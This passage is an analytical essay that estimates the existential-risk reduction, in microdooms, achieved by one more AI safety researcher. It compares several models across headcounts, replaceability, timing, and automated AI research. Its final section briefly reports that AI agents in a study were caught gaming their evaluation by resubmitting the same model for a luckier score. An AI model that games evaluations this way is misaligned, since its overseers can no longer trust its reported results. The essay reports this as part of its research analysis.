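R is the reduction at the ideal size, N is the present headcount, M is the ideal size and ln is the natural logarithm. Adding 1 to each headcount makes the effect zero when nobody works in the field. With R at 200,000 microdooms, N at 350 and M at 100,000, the total effect is about 101,800 microdooms and one more person adds 49.4. Without the added 1s, one more person adds 49.6, which rounds to 50.

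For any field of realistic size, the effect of one more person is very close to R / (N × ln M). Doubling the headcount, N, halves the result. The ideal size, M, matters much less because only its logarithm enters the formula. Raising it from 100,000 to 10 million lowers the result from 49 microdooms to 35.

The second model assumes that the 350 people now in the field together lower the risk by 10 percentage points, or 100,000 microdooms, which is an average of 286 microdooms per person. It also assumes that their impact follows a Pareto distribution in which 10% of the people account for 90% of the impact. The post estimates 31 microdooms for the median person and 269 for the person at the 90th percentile, which is still below the average.

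The third model is linear, so each added person lowers the risk by the same amount. Growth from 350 to 10,000 people lowers it by 10 percentage points, or 10.4 microdooms for each of the 9,650 newcomers, which the post rounds to 10.

The estimates of 49 and 286 microdooms per researcher differ because 49 is the marginal contribution and 286 is the average. The two models give almost the same total risk reduction and average. In the logarithmic model, the first 350 people lower the risk by 10.2 percentage points, an average of 291 microdooms each. On a logarithmic curve, the marginal contribution is roughly the average divided by ln N. Since ln 350 is 5.9, that is about 49 microdooms.

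Growth from 350 to 10,000 people lowers the risk by 10 percentage points in the linear model and by 5.8 in the logarithmic model. But the next person to join contributes almost five times as much in the logarithmic model, because early newcomers achieve most of the gain.

### The same models with later headcounts

The post gives results only for a headcount of 350. The other rows below apply the same formulas to later headcounts: McAleese's 600 technical FTE and 1,100 total FTE for 2025, and 3,000 as one reading of the "few thousand" that 80,000 Hours now gives.

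| Headcount | Logarithmic model, one more person | Pareto model, average | Linear model, one more person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 49 | 286 | 10.4 |
| 600 | 29 | 167 | 10.6 |
| 1,100 | 16 | 91 | 11.2 |
| 3,000 | 6 | 33 | 14.3 |

All results are in microdooms. In the first two models, the result is almost exactly inversely proportional to the headcount, so using 350 people when the right number was 1,100 would overstate the result about threefold.

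The linear result rises because the model still divides a reduction of 10 percentage points among the newcomers, but fewer people are left to join. At 3,000 people, 7,000 newcomers would share the 100,000 microdooms, or about 14 each. At 9,900, the last 100 would avert 1,000 each, which makes no sense. The model needs a smaller remaining reduction once some of the growth has happened. If each newcomer still averts 10.4 microdooms, as on the original line, the headcount has no effect on the marginal contribution.

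These re-runs change only the headcount, which is right only if the rest of the estimate still matches the people counted. If the count rises from 350 to 1,100 because 750 people have joined the field, the logarithmic model's fall from 49 microdooms to 16 reflects a real drop in the risk a newcomer can avert. But if those 750 people were already in the field and contribute nothing to the reduction in risk, the next specialist still averts 49 microdooms.

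The actual increase came partly from growth in the field and partly from wider counting. One assumption in the comparison of McAleese's two lists is that the field doubled between 2022 and 2025 and that wider counting multiplied the total by another 1.5. On that assumption, a field of 350 would have grown to about 700 under the old definition, and the logarithmic model gives 25 microdooms for one more specialist.

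The 600 are all technical staff, so the Pareto model should divide only the technical part of the 10 percentage points among them. If that part were three quarters (a hypothetical figure), the technical average would be 75,000 microdooms / 600, or 125 microdooms per person instead of 167.

The count of 3,000 covers a wider set of AI risks, so it needs a larger total of risk averted, but that total cannot keep rising in proportion to the headcount. For 3,000 people to average 286 microdooms each, they would have to lower existential risk by 86 percentage points. If the risk starts at 20%, eliminating it entirely would average only 67 microdooms per person.

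### From the average to the next researcher

Jordan Taylor, a PhD student working on simulations of quantum systems, published an earlier estimate in *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions* (2022). Each column of its table uses a different set of opinions about AI and the long-term future, and readers can enter their own in a spreadsheet. Taylor wanted to know how much those opinions would have to change before a career in AI safety no longer looked worthwhile.

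In the scenarios where safety work is plausibly important, Taylor gave the research community a 10% chance of averting disaster if AI would otherwise be misaligned, and divided this by the expected number of people in the field. A 10% chance is 100,000 microdooms, which averages 100 per person in a field of 1,000 and 200 in a field of 500. These averages assume that AI would be misaligned by default. If the chance of that were a hypothetical 20%, they would be 20 and 40.

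One column of the table uses a headcount of 100 people, which gives a conditional average of 1,000 microdooms per person, ten times the result for 1,000 people. A reader objected that 100 was unreasonable even as a lower bound for the next 20 years, because more than 100 people already worked directly on AI safety. The reader then found Todd's guess of about 100 and wondered whether the objection was wrong. But Todd's guess was for the field in 2022, while the table's headcount should cover everyone who would work on the problem over two decades. Taylor agreed that 100 was probably too low.

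Another commenter pointed out that the division gives the average contribution, not the marginal one. The commenter argued that the chance of averting disaster with 500 people is probably a lot more than half the chance with 1,000. Taylor had not considered this and added a correction to the spreadsheet. The correction assumes that contributions decay exponentially, so each additional researcher contributes a little less than the one before. Users set the rate of decay by answering a question about the effect of halving the field.

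This description is enough to work out what the answer to that question does. If half the field would achieve a share *h* of the full effect, then

x = 2 × ln(h / (1 − h))

marginal contribution / average contribution = x / (eˣ − 1)

Here *x* is the rate of decay multiplied by the headcount. The table below also shows the result for a power curve, where the total effect is proportional to the headcount raised to some power.

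| Share of the effect that half the field would achieve | Marginal as a share of average, exponential decay | Marginal as a share of average, power curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 65% | 74% |
| 70% | 38% | 51% |
| 80% | 18% | 32% |
| 90% | 5% | 15% |

Someone who thinks that half the field would achieve 70% of the effect should therefore reduce an average of 100 microdooms per researcher to 38 or 51 for the next researcher, depending on the curve. The correction is much larger and more uncertain at the bottom of the table, where people who agree that half the field would achieve 90% of the effect can still differ threefold in their estimates for the next researcher.

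The commenter who raised the objection suggested the method that Hassan later adopted, which assumes that each doubling of cumulative effort removes a fixed percentage of the risk. The commenter expected that a figure of 5 to 10% would give results a bit smaller than Taylor's, but possibly quite similar. This is partly because someone who thinks disaster is likely without any safety work has more probability to distribute among the levels of effort above zero.

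A third commenter doubted that anybody could write down the curve, because it might bend and returns might even increase for a while. A brilliant researcher might be unable to make AI safe alone but able to do it with a whole organisation. Someone who considers all present approaches hopeless might expect seven more doublings on the same lines to achieve little, yet think that a hundred times as much talent in the right arrangement would succeed. Nobody could predict this from a smooth formula based on present results. The objection makes any correction less certain, but it doesn't make the average a better guide to the next researcher, because using the average also makes an assumption about the curve, that it is a straight line.

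### Skewed productivity

Under the Pareto model, the most productive 35 of the 350 people account for 90,000 of the 100,000 microdooms averted, or about 2,570 each. The other 315 average 32. If 1,100 people avert the same total, split the same way, the top 110 average 818 microdooms and the other 990 average 10.

The post's percentiles do not quite fit its assumption. In an exact Pareto distribution where 10% of people account for 90% of the impact, the median would be about 25 microdooms and the 90th percentile 118, while the post gives 31 and 269. Only about 4% of people would be above the average. The average is unaffected because it depends only on the total and the headcount, but the post's figures for a typical person are rougher than they appear in its list of nine percentiles.

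Taylor argued that someone choosing a career should use the average rather than the median. People who have not entered the field may not know where in the distribution they will end up, so they should treat themselves as a random draw from it. In the field of 350, a 10% chance of averting 2,570 microdooms and a 90% chance of averting 32 has an expected value of 286 microdooms. The median describes the most likely kind of career but leaves out the small chance of a much more productive one, which accounts for most of the expected value.

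The reader who disputed the figure of 100 people replied that many newcomers can make a reasonable guess. The reader argued that somebody with published research who can get into a top PhD programme has a much higher expected impact than somebody without such a record, and that this difference might matter more than the size or neglectedness of the field. Taylor changed the post to say that people might learn this by reviewing their own fit before they enter.

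In the field of 350, a person with a 10% chance of reaching the top tenth has an expected value of 286 microdooms. That falls to 108 with a 3% chance and rises to 540 with a 20% chance. Differences in this chance can therefore change the estimate fivefold, as much as using a count of 600 instead of 3,000.

The post models skew and diminishing returns separately, but the two can be combined. If newcomers differ from one another as much as existing staff do, the top tenth of them contribute nine times the marginal average and the rest contribute about a ninth of it. In the logarithmic model with 1,100 people, a newcomer in the top tenth averts 142 microdooms and the rest avert 1.8 each on average. With 3,000 people, the figures are 52 and 0.6.

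The post concluded that one more professional averts at least one microdoom on every model. This still holds for the average newcomer to a field of 3,000, who averts about 6 microdooms. On the combined model, however, nine in ten newcomers would avert less than one microdoom on average.

### The 2026 estimates

*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* measures the effect in years of life, and the practical conclusion of its low version depends on the headcount. That version assumes that 8.3 billion people each have 40 years left to live, so extinction in 30 years would take away the last 10 years of each life, or 83 billion years in total. The field has a 1% chance of reducing the risk by 1%, which saves an expected 8.3 million years of life. With 10,000 researchers, that is about 40 years of life for each year one researcher works, or roughly one person's remaining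 lifetime.

The post compared this with giving £3,000 a year to charity, which saves 1.2 lives a year according to Effective Altruism UK. On these numbers, the donation saves slightly more lives than a year of safety research. If 1,100 people produced the same total effect over the same period, a year of research would save about nine lives, and with 3,000 people it would save three or four. The figure of 10,000 people is a cautious guess about the size of a future field, not a count, so the low estimate combines a pessimistic view of the research with a headcount about nine times McAleese's.

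The figure of nine lives saved per year of research is an average, and the £3,000 donation would again do more good if a researcher's marginal contribution were less than about an eighth of that. Both curves in the table above give a marginal contribution that small if half the field would achieve well over 90% of the effect, and the exponential curve does so from about 83%.

For the median version, the author used a headcount of 2,500. Several people had said in conversation that the field currently has 1,000 to 2,000 people, and the higher number allows for growth. If the total effect were the same, the averages with 1,100 people would be 23 microdooms per researcher and 4.5 per researcher-year, instead of 10 and 2. With 3,000 people, they would be 8 and 1.7.

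The choice among these headcounts matters less than whether the 5% reduction in risk is absolute, as the post assumes, or relative. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk part 1* notes that absolute figures make the benefit look larger by a factor of 1/r, where r is the starting risk. If the starting risk is 20% and the reduction is relative, the median result falls from 10 microdooms per researcher to 2.

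With its default inputs, *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* estimates that a new graduate's career is worth the same as donating $13.6 million to charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates charities mainly in global health. Hassan published no figure in microdooms, but his inputs allow a conversion. At his $4,000 per life saved, $13.6 million would save 3,400 lives. He estimated that 90 billion people are at stake, counting future generations and allowing a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe is permanent. Dividing 3,400 by 90 billion gives a reduction of about 0.04 in a million in the probability of an AI catastrophe. The figure is about half that under the stricter definition of a microdoom, which covers only permanent catastrophes.

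A career in this estimate averts about a thousandth as much risk as one in the logarithmic microdoom model. Much of the gap comes from the starting risk. Hassan used a 0.75% probability of an AI catastrophe, which he attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety. One of the group's members later pointed out that its published figure was 25%. The estimate is proportional to this probability, so the correction alone raises the career figure from 0.04 to about 1.3.

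Without Hassan's two personal adjustments, for inexperience and for the chance that someone else would have done the job, the estimate is about 9 microdooms for a career of 3.6 years, or 2.5 per researcher-year. That is close to the 2 microdooms in the median version of the other 2026 estimate. The agreement is partly luck, because the totals for the field come from unrelated methods, but the denominators are also similar, at 15,000 researcher-years for Hassan and 12,500 in the other post.

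Hassan's post cites McAleese's analysis for a field of about 1,100 researchers, but a headcount enters its calculation only through the 15,000 researcher-years. Under his rule of 5% per doubling, counting proportionally more people in every year, past and future, leaves the number of doublings unchanged, so the same total effect is spread over more researcher-years. Counting 3,000 people wherever Hassan counted 1,100 would raise the 15,000 to about 41,000 and cut the 0.04 to 0.014.

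His published result may also be closer to an average contribution than a marginal one, although he meant to estimate the value of one additional researcher. Applying the 5% rule directly to the next 1.7 researcher-years after the first 15,000, with the same risk and the same 30% adjustment, gives about 0.02 instead of 0.04. The post does not include the formula linking these inputs, so the source of the factor of two is uncertain. Dividing the field's whole effect in proportion to researcher-years would make the estimate too high.

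One of the post's sensitivity tests is also hard to reproduce. Hassan wrote that lowering the effect of each doubling from 5% to 3% cuts the equivalent donation from $5.1 million a year to $1 million. Under the post's rule, the donation should fall by about 40%, to $3 million. A lower forecast of catastrophe brought the donation down to $2.5 million on its own, and combining the two changes would give $1.5 million. Hassan now endorses the post only as a demonstration of what a set of sceptical assumptions implies.

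### Replaceability

Hassan multiplies by 30% to adjust for replaceability, which lowers the logarithmic model's estimate for a field of 1,100 people from 16 microdooms to about 5. Raising the headcount from 1,100 to 3,000 lowers the estimate by almost the same amount.

Hassan supported a figure above zero with Kidd's growth rates, in which applications for MATS fellowships grow faster than the field's research talent, but these rates seem to count against it. If applicants multiply faster than jobs, an employer who loses one candidate has more good alternatives, so each person hired is easier to replace. The rates would support Hassan's figure only if most of the extra applicants could not do the work, leaving employers with vacancies they could not fill.

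Taylor thought in 2022 that replaceability was much less of a worry in AI alignment than in most fields, because the field had room to grow. Someone who takes a job in a growing field may displace another applicant, but that applicant can then take a different safety job. Taylor added that this might change if money became the main limit on the field, since new staff would then compete for a fixed number of salaries.

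A reader of *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* pointed out that funding and supervision limit how many people can work at a time, so a newcomer may push a better researcher out of the field or into less useful work. Suppose the newcomer averts 16 microdooms and the displaced applicant does nothing useful elsewhere. If the applicant would have averted 14 in the same post, the field gains 2, but if the applicant would have averted 20, the field loses 4, even though the newcomer's research is good.

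The microdoom models' estimates of marginal contribution are for adding one position to the field, so they suit a funder who is paying for a new position. Someone applying for an existing position also needs to make the replaceability adjustment.

### How far to trust an explicit estimate

At $5,000 per life, *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* values one microdoom at $40 million, counting only the 8 billion people now alive. Under the logarithmic model, one more researcher is therefore worth about $2 billion in a field of 350 and about $630 million in a field of 1,100. From numbers like these, the author concluded that if GiveWell wanted to save as many lives as possible, it would probably recommend only AI safety organisations.

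A commenter answered with an argument that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, had made in 2011. Karnofsky wrote that when many inputs to an expected-value formula are guesses, people should combine its result with a prior, which is what they would have believed without the formula, rather than take the result literally. The less reliable the formula is, the less weight they should give it. He thought most people who tried to be conservative did not adjust nearly enough. The commenter noted that GiveWell finds such estimates hard even in global health, where researchers can check results against experience, but still found the AI safety work important.

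This adjustment can be large. Suppose someone's prior for one more researcher is 1 microdoom, give or take a factor of 10, and the logarithmic model's estimate of 49 microdooms is accurate to within a factor of 100. Averaging the two on a logarithmic scale, weighted by precision, gives the prior four fifths of the weight and the model one fifth. The combined estimate is 49 to the power of 0.2, or about 2.2 microdooms.

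With 1,100 people instead of 350, the model's result falls from 49 to 16, but the combined estimate falls only from 2.2 to 1.7. The headcount seems to matter much less in the combined estimate because the prior stayed at 1 microdoom while the field tripled. Keeping the prior fixed is hard to justify for someone who believes in diminishing returns, and the headcount is among the better-known inputs. It is more reasonable to apply the doubt to the effect of the whole field and then divide by the best available headcount, in which case an error in the count still affects the result in full.

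Other objections, about the direction and timing of the effect, would remain even if the headcount were accurate. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky commented on Hassan's post that it is hard to have a positive impact at all, and that even worthless research does harm by taking attention away from better work. Hassan suggested adding a 10% chance that safety research raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it, which would multiply the expected effect by 0.8. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, thought adjusting the model was less important than newcomers having a theory of how past safety work did harm and how they would avoid repeating it.

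A microdoom is a reduction in total existential risk, so the number of microdooms averted by the same work also depends on how long the danger lasts, which is disputed. Suppose the risk is 1% a year and the field halves it for ten years. If the danger then ends, the field has averted about 47,000 microdooms, or 42 per person for 1,100 people. If the risk instead stays at 1% a year for another 90 years, the same work averts about 19,000 microdooms, or 17 per person, because humanity may well suffer a catastrophe later anyway.

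## How growth of the field changes one person's share

Dividing a 10-point reduction in risk among the 600 people in McAleese's technical count for 2025 gives an average of 167 microdooms each. If the reduction takes ten years, that figure is too high, because people who join after 2025 will do much of the work. If the field grows by 21% a year, the rate in McAleese's fitted curve, it will have about 4,000 people by 2035. Someone who worked in it for all ten years would then avert about 55 microdooms on average.

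### Researcher-years in a growing field

If *N* people work in the field today and it grows at a yearly rate *g*, it has N × (1 + g)ᵗ people after *t* years. Adding up their working time over *T* years gives

total researcher-years = N × ((1 + g)ᵀ − 1) / ln(1 + g)

As *g* approaches zero, the total approaches N × T, the figure for a field that stays the same size.

The same total is the final headcount minus the starting one, divided by ln(1 + g). For 600 people and 21% annual growth, the headcount after ten years is 4,036, so the total is (4,036 − 600) / ln(1.21), or about 18,000 researcher-years. The formula uses a logarithm because it assumes people join throughout the year. Counting only those present at the start of each year would give about 16,400, because that leaves out the work newcomers do in the year they join.

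The table gives the total researcher-years for a field that starts with 600 people. The numbers in brackets are the average microdooms per researcher-year if the field lowers existential risk by 10 percentage points.

| Growth per year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,800 (56) | 3,000 (33) | 6,000 (17) |
| 21% | 2,400 (41) | 5,000 (20) | 18,000 (5.5) |
| 30% | 2,700 (37) | 6,200 (16) | 29,200 (3.4) |
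| 40% | 3,100 (32) | 7,800 (13) | 49,800 (2.0) |

The 30% rate is the growth in technical work, calculated from McAleese's unrounded totals for 2022 and 2025. The 40% rate, used here as a high case, is his rounded figure for technical and non-technical work together.

Growth of 21% lowers the average by about a quarter over three years, from 56 microdooms to 41, and by two thirds over ten years. Raising the growth rate from 21% to 30% adds 13% to the three-year total and 62% to the ten-year total. The 62% increase is slightly larger than the effect of replacing McAleese's 604 technical staff with 940, the highest corrected count.

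Steady percentage growth for ten years is a strong assumption. At 40% a year, the field would have more than 17,000 people by 2035, all of whom would need funding and supervision. If the field instead kept adding 109 people a year, the average increase between McAleese's two technical counts, it would do 11,450 researcher-years of work in ten years. The average would then be 8.7 microdooms per researcher-year, roughly midway between the results for no growth and for 21% growth on a logarithmic scale.

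These totals also leave out work from before 2025. If the technical field had always grown at 21% a year, it would have done about 3,100 researcher-years of work by then (N / ln(1 + g)). If this earlier work helps to produce the 10 points, it belongs in the denominator. Adding it lowers the ten-year average from 5.5 to 4.7 microdooms and the three-year average from 41 to 18. Over a short period, past work changes the result more than future growth does.

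### When the length of the period is uncertain

Suppose an estimator thinks the critical period is equally likely to last three years or ten. At 21% growth, the expected total is about 10,200 researcher-years, and dividing the 10 points by that total gives 9.8 microdooms per researcher-year. But the average is 41 if the period lasts three years and 5.5 if it lasts ten, so the expected average is 23. The estimator should divide separately for each possible length and then average the results, because dividing by the expected total gives too little weight to the case in which few people do the work.

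Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, made the same point about averaging. He compared extra work on the safety of AI that arrives within 20 years with extra work on AI that arrives in the five decades after that. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied the inputs:

- The early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as the later one.
- Present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early arrival.
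- The later problem would receive ten times as much work in total.

Multiplying these median answers gives 3.3, so extra work on the less likely scenario was about three times as valuable. Only five people estimated the last ratio, and their answers ranged from 1.4 to 30. At 1.4, the product would be about 0.5, and work on the later scenario would be worth more.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) estimates that a future without an AI takeover is worth 30 to 50% more if AI research is automated by 2035 than if it is automated by 2027, mainly because extreme concentration of power is less likely. A researcher would therefore need to achieve 30 to 50% more risk reduction in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought considers it plausible that experienced people who can start direct work immediately would achieve this, but thinks funders could do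 more in the 2035 scenario, because large sums are hard to spend well in a couple of years.

In the runs above, the average reduction in risk per researcher-year is more than seven times as high over three years as over ten, well above Forethought's threshold. But this assumes that the field lowers the risk by 10 points in both cases. If it could lower the risk by only 1.35 points in three years, the two averages would be equal.

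### A researcher-year in 2020 and in 2025

If the technical field had 107 to 168 researchers in 2020, as McAleese's 2022 table implies, one researcher-year was 0.6% to 0.9% of that year's technical work. With 604 FTE in 2025, it was 0.17%. One person's share therefore fell by a factor of 3.6 to 5.6 in five years.

A person who does a larger share of one year's work does not necessarily account for a larger share of the field's total effect. If an estimate divides that effect equally among all researcher-years from 2020 to 2035, a researcher-year in 2020 gets the same credit as one in 2025. Giving the 2020 researcher-year 3.6 to 5.6 times as much credit is justified only if the field achieved as much in 2020 as in 2025, with far fewer people. Whether it did depends on how output changes as a field grows.

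### Whether output grows in step with people

McAleese's result that twice as many contributors write twice as many posts comes from the formula for Lotka's law, which he applied to the Alignment Forum in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*:

Y = C / Xⁿ

*Y* is the number of people who have published *X* posts, *C* is the number who have published exactly one, and *n* determines how quickly *Y* falls as *X* rises. McAleese took *C* to be 80 for a six-month period and found that *n* = 2.3 fitted the forum best. The formula then gives about 80 people with one post, 16 with two and 6 with three, who together wrote about 130 posts (80 + 32 + 18). He extended the sum to more prolific authors, then repeated it with *C* doubled.

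The number of posts doubles because replacing 80 with 160 in the formula doubles the number of people at every level of output. Lotka's law describes how unequal authors' output is at one time, and McAleese assumed that the same pattern would hold in a field twice the size. His calculation therefore doesn't test whether people publish less as a field grows.

A larger field should also contain more exceptional people. The formula predicts at least one person at each level up to six posts when there are 80 single-post authors, and up to nine posts when there are 160. McAleese likewise expected growth to bring in more talented researchers, which would help if progress depends more on the quality of research than on the quantity.

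McAleese cautioned that more posts need not mean faster progress. A post that repeats a familiar argument counts the same as one that solves a problem. He also expected skills and tools for summarising research to become more valuable as the number of articles rose. This suggests one way returns could diminish, since researchers in a larger field have more to read and may spend more of their time keeping up with one another.

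The number of posts can therefore grow as fast as the number of people while the effect of each post falls. The table below spreads a 10-percentage-point reduction in risk over ten years in which the field grows 21% a year from 600 people. It shows the average microdooms averted per researcher-year at the start and end of the period, under three assumptions about the effect of each year's work.

| Assumption about the yearly effect | 2025 | 2035 |
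|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the headcount | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Proportional to the square root of the headcount | 10 | 3.8 |
| The same every year | 17 | 2.5 |

With a constant yearly effect, the field lowers the risk by one point a year even though it has almost seven times as many people by the end. This would happen if each doubling of cumulative work lowered the risk by the same amount, because a field growing at a steady percentage rate would then achieve the same reduction every year. Hassan's estimate and the logarithmic microdoom model both use curves of this general kind, although the microdoom model applies its curve to headcount instead of cumulative work.

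### Early work and late work

In the lower two rows of the table, early researchers get more credit because they reached the easier problems first. If one of them had done something else, a later researcher could have solved the same easy problem and left a harder one unsolved, so the field would not necessarily have lost all the progress credited to the early researcher. Diminishing returns alone therefore do not make an extra researcher-year more valuable when it comes early.

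In his first model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that people know very little about how hard the problem is, so the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of all the work done before the deadline. The value of a little extra work is inversely proportional to that total, which includes both past and future work. In the running example, the total is about 3,100 researcher-years before 2025 plus 18,000 after it. One more researcher-year averts about 2.5 microdooms whether it falls in 2025 or 2035.

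An extra researcher-year averts more risk if early work brings in later workers. In his second model, growth comes entirely from the work already done, so a 1% increase in past work leaves the cumulative total 1% higher from then on. An extra researcher-year in 2025 raises the total by 1 part in 3,100 instead of 1 part in 21,000, and averts about 17 microdooms. An extra researcher-year in 2020, when the total was about 1,200 on the same growth curve, averts about 43 microdooms.

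Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The second may exaggerate the value of early technical work, because rapid progress in AI would probably have attracted some governments, students and donors even if the field had been smaller in 2020. But newcomers need supervisors, and somebody has to train those supervisors first.

The value of early work also depends on its type. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord argued that people are "nearsighted" about distant dangers. Someone who spends a decade on the safety of one kind of AI may find out later that another kind matters more, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that new tools have made it easy. Ord thought that specific research done too early could have less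 than a tenth of the value it would have later.

Ord also thought that early work could be worth ten times as much if it helped the field grow or choose a better direction. An hour spent recruiting people early on might produce a hundred hours of work later. At 21% growth, a hundredfold increase would take about 24 years, so Ord's hundred hours would need either a long period or much faster growth. He was less certain that people should also start early because some research has to happen in sequence. If a problem requires ten successive discoveries that each take a year, a thousand people can't solve it in one year.

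Ord's tenfold estimates matter more than most disputes over headcounts. In a total of 18,000 researcher-years, a year spent training several good researchers may deserve many times the average credit, while a year of early research on a problem that turns out to be irrelevant may deserve almost none. Ord wrote when a survey of AI experts put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040, and his advice to put off most specific research assumed decades remained. The case for waiting is weaker for someone who expects the critical period within a few years.

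*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) gives another argument for early work. It notes that the designers of early Internet protocols often paid little attention to security, and that users still suffer the consequences. It also cites a report for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. The estimate is about individual systems, so it doesn't imply that a research field has 75% of its effect in its first years. Safety research from 2020 influences a system built in 2030 only if the system's developers use the results.

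Recent economic models give conditions under which early or late work is better. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes its systems more capable. The model covers 18 months in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts, and the danger rises as AI improves. Safety knowledge reduces all later danger, so knowledge that arrives early protects more of the period. If safety research draws its extra computing power from customers, the company should do more of it near the start, unless safety research quickly becomes more productive.

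*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a companion model to estimate the value of pausing AI development for a month. A pause at the start lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.117. If the probability of catastrophe is 75%, this lowers it by about 3 percentage points. The benefit shrinks the later the pause begins, and from about month 16 a pause does harm, because it prolongs exposure to an already dangerous system and there is little further danger to prevent. The model's conclusion can reverse if stronger AI makes later safety research much more productive.

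These models measure computing power and months of delay rather than people, and they cover a much shorter period than 2020 to 2035. They also spread the danger over the whole period. If nearly all the danger came at one moment in 2035, knowledge gained in 2026 would protect against the same risk as knowledge gained in 2034, and the argument for doing the work early would no longer hold.

The opposite view is that most useful safety work will happen at "crunch time", shortly before or after the first dangerous systems appear, because researchers can then study those systems instead of weaker substitutes. With 21% annual growth, the last of the ten years contains about 3,700 of the 18,000 researcher-years. If that year produces 90% of the effect, each of its researcher-years averts about 24 microdooms, compared with 0.7 for each earlier one.

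The 90% figure is invented, and the division ignores what early researchers did to prepare later ones. If the people working in 2035 use methods and software from 2026, or learned the subject from someone who was working then, part of the 24 microdooms should be credited to earlier work. Averaging over all researcher-years avoids the need to estimate that part, but it treats every researcher-year as equally valuable.

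### AI systems that do safety research

The calculations so far assume that only people do safety research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment had more promising directions than researchers to pursue them. They built AI agents that outperformed human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

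In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents on ten known faults in AI models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). Five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, testing them and sharing the results. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

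Chen and colleagues did not consider this a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. They thought it supported a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods and people refine those methods. Still, the difference in cost is large. Running five agents for 48 hours on all ten faults takes at most 2,400 agent-hours, or about 1.2 researcher-years at 2,000 hours a year. At the paper's rate of $4 an hour for running the model, that costs $9,600, which would pay for 64 hours of human work at the researchers' rate of $150 an hour. The $4 does not include the cost of the computers that trained and tested the models.

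A human headcount leaves out all of this work, so total output can grow much faster than the number of people. Suppose the technical field grows by 21% a year from 600 people and AI raises output per person by 50% a year, an invented rate. Total output then grows by 81.5% a year. Over five years, people work about 5,000 researcher-years, but the field's output equals that of 18,800 researcher-years at 2025 productivity. If the field averts 100,000 microdooms in that time, the average is 20 per human researcher-year but only 5.3 per researcher-year at 2025 productivity.

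The right figure for a person's contribution depends on how people and AI systems work together, and *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* considers two cases. If AI systems add their own research to what people do, a person who works at the 2025 rate gets credit for 5.3 microdooms a year, and AI systems account for nearly three quarters of the total. If AI systems can only do useful research under expert direction, each expert makes many systems productive, so the average of 20 is more appropriate, and expertise that people gain now would be worth more later. One commenter doubted that supervision would remain the bottleneck for long, and thought that people should work on ways to use powerful AI safely because every area of research would benefit.

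Chen and colleagues' results give some support to the additive view for problems with good tests. Agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. But people had chosen the faults, the tests and the rules, and the agents had read the human research on each fault. Human and AI contributions are also hard to separate in Gan's paper. A count of authors would credit all of the work to Gan, who is the only author and takes responsibility for the content, but who used Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft.

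More output may also contain more mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment includes many vague tasks whose results people can't easily check, so automated research could look convincing but contain serious errors that nobody notices. The ten faults that Chen and colleagues studied all have public tests, yet their monitor still caught agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. An estimator who values AI output the same as human work should have some reason to think people can tell good results from bad ones.

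The amount of AI labour is also much harder to project than the number of people. Companies can start thousands of agents as soon as they have a system that can do the work, but they can use those agents to make AI more capable instead of safer. According to Wiblin's introduction to an interview with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, recorded in October 2025, no company had committed to using a specific share of its AI labour for safety at crunch time. An estimate for the next ten years therefore depends on a decision that the companies had not made, and that can't be predicted from past growth in hiring.
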